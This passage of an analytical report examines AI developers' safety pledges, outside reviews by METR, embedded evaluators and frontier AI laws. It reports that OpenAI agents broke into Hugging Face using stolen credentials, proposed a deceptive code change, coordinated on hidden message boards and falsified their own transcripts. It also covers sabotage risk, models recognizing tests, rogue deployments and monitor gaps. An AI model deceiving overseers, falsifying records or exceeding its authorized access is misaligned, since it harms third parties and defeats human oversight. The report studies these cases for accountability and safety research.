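The best argument against the revision is that a promise to pause matters most when a company has strong reasons not to pause. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, a leader cuts safety when a rival is close behind, which is the situation in which Anthropic no longer promises to delay. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a significant lead and whether its competitors' safeguards are strong. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders consider the old commitments broken and now expect safety work that won't interfere much with business plans.

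Anthropic probably didn't violate the wording of its policy, which had always allowed the board to approve changes. The revision may well make its risk assessments more honest, since a bad result no longer forces a pause, but it also gives a bad result less effect. Anthropic could instead have reduced the pressure on its staff by keeping the pause and letting an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. It recommends something close to this for the whole industry.

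Anthropic weakened its pledge in February but still halted some training after its models' break-ins. Anyone scoring its written commitments would have recorded the weaker pledge and might have missed the pause.

### What the developers' staff asked for

Many people inside these companies agree that no developer can be relied on to slow down alone. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 28, 2026), which Amodei also signed, they warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace.

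The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the developers didn't ask for an immediate pause and disagree with one another on many other issues.

A copy of the signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 entries from the first day, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories by August 2. Kaplan signed, as did OpenAI's Pachocki and Jain, and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed about two months later.

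Many executives signed the letter and OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, so it wasn't a protest by staff against management. Signing also placed little burden on an employer, because the letter committed no company to anything. People chose whether to sign, so the list doesn't show what share of employees agree. The letter also doesn't address whether any developer has kept its earlier promises. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories were anonymous. Some may have feared for their jobs or just wanted privacy.

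The letter is still useful evidence about delegation, because several of the people who decide how fast to develop AI have said that competition limits their freedom to slow down. They may be exaggerating, since this claim also excuses them from acting alone, but it matches what the race models predict. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace" AI development so that society can prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

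The Future of Life Institute found that none of the pause proposals that developers had made by June defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

### How far to trust the scores

Public documents are better evidence of what a company discloses than of how safe it is. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, so a company that protected its model weights well but didn't disclose how would have scored the same as one that left them exposed. Companies have good security reasons not to disclose such details. The Future of Life Institute also can't verify what companies report, and it admits it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor safety.

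A company can also publish a lot and still be careless. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The raters aren't neutral either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its panelists share its concerns. One panelist, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A developer could reasonably oppose that call and lose marks for it. The institute also keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't check whether one severe grader lowered a company's score.

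Mistral objects that the Index penalizes companies that release their model weights, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That may be fair for some indicators, but releasing weights doesn't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral had published neither.

A stricter panel would lower every company's grades but might not change their order. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's. The order of the top three therefore hardly depends on how much each domain counts, although OpenAI scores slightly higher than Anthropic on risk assessment. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to rank one above the other.

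The White House study ranked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in nearly the same order as the panel did, with only OpenAI and Anthropic swapped, even though it took its indicators from the companies' own commitments. This is some evidence that the panel's opinions didn't produce the ranking. But both groups of raters relied heavily on the companies' own documents, so they may have rewarded the companies that write the most.

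Scores for kept promises can also favor companies that promise little. A developer that keeps eight of ten demanding commitments scores 80%, while one that makes only two easy commitments can score 100%. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by holding every company to the same commitments, and the Index avoids it by using a fixed standard. It remains a problem for anyone who checks a company only against its own safety framework.

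Vague promises are also safer for developers to make than precise ones. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher, writing for a watchdog called the Midas Project, reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. Outsiders could catch this because xAI had given a number. A later xAI model scored 49%, which may mean that it was slightly more honest or that xAI had trained it to do well on the test. When critics accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, the company could answer that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

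These checks are more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare a dated promise with what the company later did. Readers can also confirm that pause pledges were weakened or that a safety framework is missing without sharing the panel's views. But these checks only work for conduct that leaves a public record. Before the attack on Hugging Face, nobody could have learned from OpenAI's publications that its monitors didn't cover the ExploitGym tests. An outsider would have needed access to the company's internal systems.

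## What outside reviewers of AI developers have found

Since 2025, METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, tested internal models from four companies, and worked inside OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. It has usually agreed with the developer that the risk of a catastrophe was low, even when it thought the developer's evidence didn't establish this.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

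| Review | What Anthropic claimed | What METR worked from | Was the risk low? | How good was the argument? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal documents, written answers, interviews | Yes | Mostly sound |
| March 2026 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report and other internal material | Yes | Weak in several places |
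| May 2026 | Very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research | One section of a report and some internal material | Yes | Inadequate |
| October 2026 | Low risk from misalignment as of July 2026 | Full internal report only | Probably | Inadequate to rule out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Low risk from automated research as of July 2026 | Full report and extensive internal data | Yes | Models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |

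Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as doing deliberately poor work on safety research or tampering with its successors' training data. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 made too many mistakes on long tasks to carry out such sabotage, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex work, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

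For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic filled in a checklist of assumptions behind the argument in its risk report. One concerned training pressure on the model's written reasoning. If a developer penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and its reasoning will then look innocent whatever it is doing. Anthropic first answered that it had applied a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

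Anthropic's first answer was wrong in a way that favored the company. This was probably an honest mistake, since its own staff corrected the answer once somebody asked.

METR had reservations about the rest of the argument too. It thought Opus 4 might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without reasoning about them in words, which would make innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence than Anthropic believed. METR also wanted to verify Anthropic's checklist answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had completed only one such interview when it published.

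An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and the final version listed three, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. The fixes improved the report, but readers of the final review saw a stronger argument than the one Anthropic had originally thought good enough. In 2026 METR began publishing separate reviews of the original and revised reports, and it recommends reading the review of the original.

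METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered Opus 4.6. METR's main doubt was about Anthropic's alignment assessment, because the model might have recognized the tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible evidence, but nobody has it when deciding whether to release a model.

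METR criticized Anthropic more sharply in its May review. Anthropic had argued that neither Opus 4.6 nor any weaker Anthropic model was likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that people are bad at estimating such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research dangerously before automating it completely.

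METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own later tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR noted in an updated version that the review didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had been training that more capable model since at least February.

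### Limited models and weak safeguards

By August 2026, Anthropic was making a more elaborate argument. Its *Risk Report* (2026) claims, among other things, that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from narrower kinds of misalignment.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public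 version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reviewer can accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous goals and, if it does, a 2% chance that it could cause a catastrophe before anyone stopped it. The risk is 0.2%, even if the developer's alignment training achieved nothing. Now suppose the next model is equally likely to have dangerous goals but is so much more capable that the 2% becomes 50%. The risk rises to 5%. Alignment training that cut the chance of dangerous goals from 10% to 1% would have kept the risk at 0.5%.

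METR's agreement in October depended mainly on the equivalent of the 2%, the number most likely to change as models improve. A favorable review of one model is therefore weak evidence about the next. Reviews also take time. METR's November review covered Anthropic's models as of July 15 and came out 113 days later. That is slightly longer than the usual gap between major models, which Gomez and colleagues reported as about 110 days.

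In November METR returned to automated research, this time with far more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk in July had been low, but METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such thresholds are meant to make a developer prepare before a model becomes dangerous, so a disagreement about whether a company has crossed one may matter more than agreement about the current risk.

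On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate concern, since in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model a race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but outsiders can't check how well the hidden evidence supports its conclusions. Even METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret much of it.

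### A pilot at four companies

A developer that writes its own risk report also chooses the argument that reviewers will examine. In a pilot, METR made its own assessment instead. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI internally.

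METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them hard to shut down. It expected that such deployments could become substantially harder to shut down in the coming months.

METR published its warning about AI agents in May, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched those agents itself, so they weren't quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, but the warning looks well judged. It didn't lead OpenAI to monitor the ExploitGym tests. After a general warning about AI agents, a company still has to work out which of its own experiments to worry about.

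The four companies had no right to veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But a company could withdraw at any point before approving the use of its information, and METR had agreed not to announce withdrawals. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and left.

METR was unusually open about how its relationships with the companies affected its work. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and had little bearing on its main assessment. It objected to redactions only if they seemed fairly important, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Outsiders can therefore compare developers using scores that mostly reflect public documents, or read METR's better-informed account, which avoids comparing them.

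### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed on July 29 to let outsiders investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees did the work with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13. This left out the message boards that agents had been using since May and their further break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after July 13. OpenAI and the outside reviewers agreed on seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what they did and why. One, which OpenAI requested, was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behavior. The agreement excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes were any good.

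A narrow scope made sense for what was originally a two-day visit. However, it meant the investigators could explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face but not why nobody at OpenAI stopped them.

OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the limits of this data in their early drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit, in mid-August, they received 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Until then they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was the name of an agent, which had sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, they might have published a much less accurate account. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting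 them back, because it had no obligation to do so.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read. The investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, even though the same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of Sol check the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

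Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but couldn't rule it out. Using another company's model might have been safer, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential records. The investigators also couldn't question the model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down.

The investigators found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of its own record, so that it appeared to have run a different command from the one it ran. All the examples the investigators found were small tests. But monitors and outside reviewers rely on these transcripts, so agents that can falsify them could undermine any oversight that depends on reading what a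 model did.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Visiting investigators depend on the records a company collects for them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to employees. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluation in September 2026, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

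In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies also jointly pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). As Anthropic describes it, this pledge is weaker than Amodei's and Altman's promises because it doesn't specify employee-like access.

Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees had begun working inside the company. They have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero emphasized in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The company also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

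OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

| | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Four assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to an employee's | Some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the assessment |
| Scope | Risk assessments of the company's models and practices | Particular questions or training runs agreed in advance |
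| Payment | None, under METR's standard policy | None for METR, under the same policy |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Independent, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Power to stop work | None announced | None announced |

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI says it meets the White House Accord, a claim Mowshowitz finds plausible. He also reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable.

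METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can decide what to look for within that run, and the inspections in Gujarat suggest that this freedom is valuable. But its first assessment won't cover other runs, so METR will miss the worst problems if they are in a smaller one.

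Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training has rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

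Under a stricter rule, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning about a training run. If nobody wrote the warning down and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its findings. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings, but it also gives managers a reason to keep awkward discussions out of writing.

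Anthropic's own test of independence is that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does fairly well on the financial part, although it gets free access to expensive models, which is worth a lot to a research organization. Accenture does worse, because Anthropic pays it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the problem and says pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding was also one part of the Gujarat reform.

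Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, may not count as an outside reviewer. Its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps fix a training run isn't well placed to judge that run.

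### Doubts about the reviewers

Even a fully independent reviewer might not know how to measure the risk. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, doubts that the field is ready for auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify or disprove. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Huo reports wider doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence.

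Cotra thinks outside evaluators can be useful, but she wants the evidence to be public because she believes nobody can develop safety standards from private judgments. METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard it will be to make the evidence public, since the closer reviewers get to a company's most important research, the more of their evidence the company will want to redact.

Alignment science is immature, but that is a better reason to doubt a reviewer's finding of no problems than to do without reviewers. METR noticed that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer and asked how the company had trained a model's reasoning, and neither required a theory of alignment. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

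In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent, and has only authority that Anthropic can take back. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with staff from AI developers. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks the same standard might rule out METR altogether.

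These ties are a reasonable concern, since the forensic experts in Murrie and Boccaccini's experiment were mostly unaware of their own bias. METR's record is mixed evidence. It agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all five reviews, which could mean that the risk really was low or that METR was too generous. But it also published serious criticisms that a reviewer mainly trying to please the company would have left out, including the judgment that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold.

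Stricter rules on social ties would also shrink an already small pool of reviewers. Most people who understand frontier training either work for a developer or know people who do. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. That should produce more evaluators, but many of them would owe their careers to money from a company they might have to criticize. Having two teams with different backgrounds examine the same model and publish separately would help more than adding people to a single team.

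Dependence on invitations is harder to deal with. METR admits that it needs good relationships with companies, and one reader of its pilot report commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. During the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues knew that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their concern was partly for the public, because a company that regrets inviting one investigator may never invite another. An investigator that companies couldn't exclude wouldn't face this choice.

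Companies worry about leaks. An evaluator who works with several developers could reveal one company's secrets to another, even by accident. OpenAI has dismissed a researcher who worked with METR, in the dispute over sensitive information. METR's protections include six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only a small group inside METR can see the information. These rules reduce the number of people who could leak something, but they also mean that fewer colleagues can check a reviewer's work. That is a real drawback when the evidence is as hard to interpret as the material METR saw at Anthropic.

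### What outside review has changed

Outside review has led companies to correct their records. Anthropic revised its account of how it trained Opus 4, and it also discovered a break-in while preparing records for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR found a set that their own search had missed. These transcripts revealed the break-in, which was the fourth incident. Anthropic might not have found it without the work of preparing its records for an outsider.

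Reviewers have also gained better terms. METR's 2025 review had to go through Anthropic's publication process under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review that METR released on October 20, 2026, though it made no redactions. Anthropic has given up that veto for the embedded METR team. Anthropic made this change voluntarily, so it could presumably take the veto back when the agreement ends.

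No outside reviewer in any of these cases had the power to block a training run or a release, and several reviews covered models that people were already using. The developers themselves decided to pause training in 2026 and to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A critical review can still embarrass a company that wants to look more careful than its rivals, which may influence its next decision. But METR hasn't concluded in any of these reviews that a model was too dangerous to keep using, so nobody knows whether a developer would stop on a reviewer's advice or invite that reviewer back.

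## Laws that trigger safety duties for AI developers

No outside reviewer has had the power to make an AI developer act, but a legislature can give that power to a regulator or a court. California was the first US state to pass a safety law for the most advanced models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 but signed SB 53 a year later, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2, 2025.

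### What sets off a duty

All three state laws start by defining a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations in its original training run and another 3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold. A company can usually work out before training whether a model will exceed it, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also covers a developer that only intends to use that much computing power.

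The threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, and the small model may stay under the threshold. The first version of RAISE, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, but the final version doesn't mention them.

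The heaviest duties fall only on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The laws count affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid these duties by splitting itself up. But a start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales could train the world's most dangerous model without having to write a safety framework. It would have to report critical incidents, but the penalties for not reporting them apply only to large developers.

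The EU bases its trigger on capability. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a model poses "systemic risk" if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent ones. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Capability indicates danger better than computing power does, but a capability trigger can miss a dangerous model if the test is weak or the model detects that it is being tested.

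Developers and outsiders can also disagree about when a model has changed enough to need new tests. In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher reports that Google first said the old evaluations applied, then said it had done additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made the Midas Project suspect that Deep Think had already been running on a new model. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but lets each developer explain in its framework how much modification is enough.

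Using a model internally triggers a reporting duty in California, New York and Illinois. Large developers must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, normally every three months. A developer can set another reasonable schedule on its own in California, but needs the state's agreement in New York and Illinois. A quarterly summary may arrive after the company has moved on to its next model, and it will contain little if the company has assessed little.

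A duty to report incidents applies only after something has gone wrong and the developer has noticed. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its January break-in. A reporting law therefore needs inspections or penalties for poor monitoring, so that developers don't benefit from failing to detect incidents.

### What the laws require

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
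| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Main documents | Public safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same | Framework and pre-release model report for the EU's AI Office, under the Code of Practice |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 or 5 days for some incidents under the Code |
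| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In each state, a developer that learns of an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours. The laws also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

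New York nearly had a much stronger law. The original RAISE bill required "appropriate safeguards", barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto it (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). She and the bill's sponsor compromised on a text much closer to California's, and she signed it in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

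The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which sets out the compromise, also creates an office in the state's financial regulator. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs. The office can consider new reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. Because models change quickly, this may eventually matter more than the 72-hour deadline.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have technical expertise and can see unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of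 the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat before the reform.

California and Illinois protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation. In California, once an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so by itself it wouldn't have protected the OpenAI researcher who says he lost his job over how he communicated with the evaluator METR.

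### Whether any safeguard is compulsory

None of the state laws requires a particular safeguard. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds, applies protections and manages internal use, and must then follow it. If the framework doesn't promise to monitor hacking tests, the developer can leave them unmonitored without violating it. In terms of the delegation models, the states hold developers to the level of safety they choose but set no minimum.

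A developer can also lower the level. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, but nobody has to approve the change. The developer can also keep its more demanding promises out of the legally binding document. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. An Illinois auditor who checked Anthropic against a document like that would probably pass the company. Certification under Responsible Care had the same weakness.

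Article 55 of the EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a company could follow a weak framework perfectly and still break the law. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary and can help developers demonstrate compliance. Developers that sign it must carry out a full risk assessment at least before they put a model on the market. If they find a risk unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess it again. They write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but must justify them in a framework that the AI Office can read without redactions.

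Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. None of these American state laws grants an equivalent power. However, IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* says the Act doesn't cover models that a company uses only for research or development before putting them on the market. This is a large gap because OpenAI's and Anthropic's worst known incidents happened during internal tests.

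Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, defends the American approach by arguing that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define good standards and that technologists should lead. This is a strong argument against writing detailed technical rules into a statute, but a weaker one against a general duty like the one New York dropped, which would have left developers to find the safeguards and a court to decide whether they were adequate.

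California's $1 million fine is also small. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much every 26 minutes, and the EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. A public finding that a developer broke its own safety rules might hurt it more than California's fine, but someone would have to make that finding first.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first dispute under SB 53 over whether a developer had broken its own framework came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, the watchdog Gallagher writes for, alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with this classification, and that OpenAI hadn't met the required standard.

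According to Gallagher, OpenAI announced in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards. But on page 29, OpenAI acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to evaluate. Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

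Even if OpenAI's reading was honest, a safeguard that depends on an ability the company can't measure may never take effect. OpenAI could have avoided this by applying the safeguard until it had a test good enough to rule out the ability.

Before 2026, this would have been a dispute about a broken promise, but under SB 53 it may be a violation, at least if the Preparedness Framework was the document OpenAI relied on to comply. The law's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not failure to follow a framework, so an honest misreading might not be a complete defence. But only California's attorney general can bring a case, and Gallagher reports no official finding either way. Without a ruling, other developers can only guess how precisely they have to keep their promises, so their safest response is to make fewer or vaguer ones.

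### Applying the laws to the attack on Hugging Face

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Suppose the other laws had been fully in force too, and the models involved were over the computing thresholds.

| | Before the attack | During the attack, July 11–13 | After OpenAI made the connection, about July 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Follow its own framework and send summaries of internal risk | No duty to stop | Report by about August 4, if the attack qualifies |
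| New York | The same | No duty to stop | Report by about July 23, if it qualifies |
| Illinois | The same, with a yearly audit | No duty to stop | Report by about July 23, if it qualifies; answer to the next audit |
| European Union | Assess and mitigate risks from released models | No automatic stop | Report by about July 25 under the Code, if it qualifies; the Commission could restrict a released model |
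| Original RAISE text | Have a safety protocol and appropriate safeguards for released models | No automatic stop | Report by about July 23, if it qualifies |

It isn't clear that the attack would qualify as a "critical safety incident" under the three states' laws, which define the term almost identically. Two of the four kinds of incident require death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. No known harm from the attack comes close to meeting these requirements.

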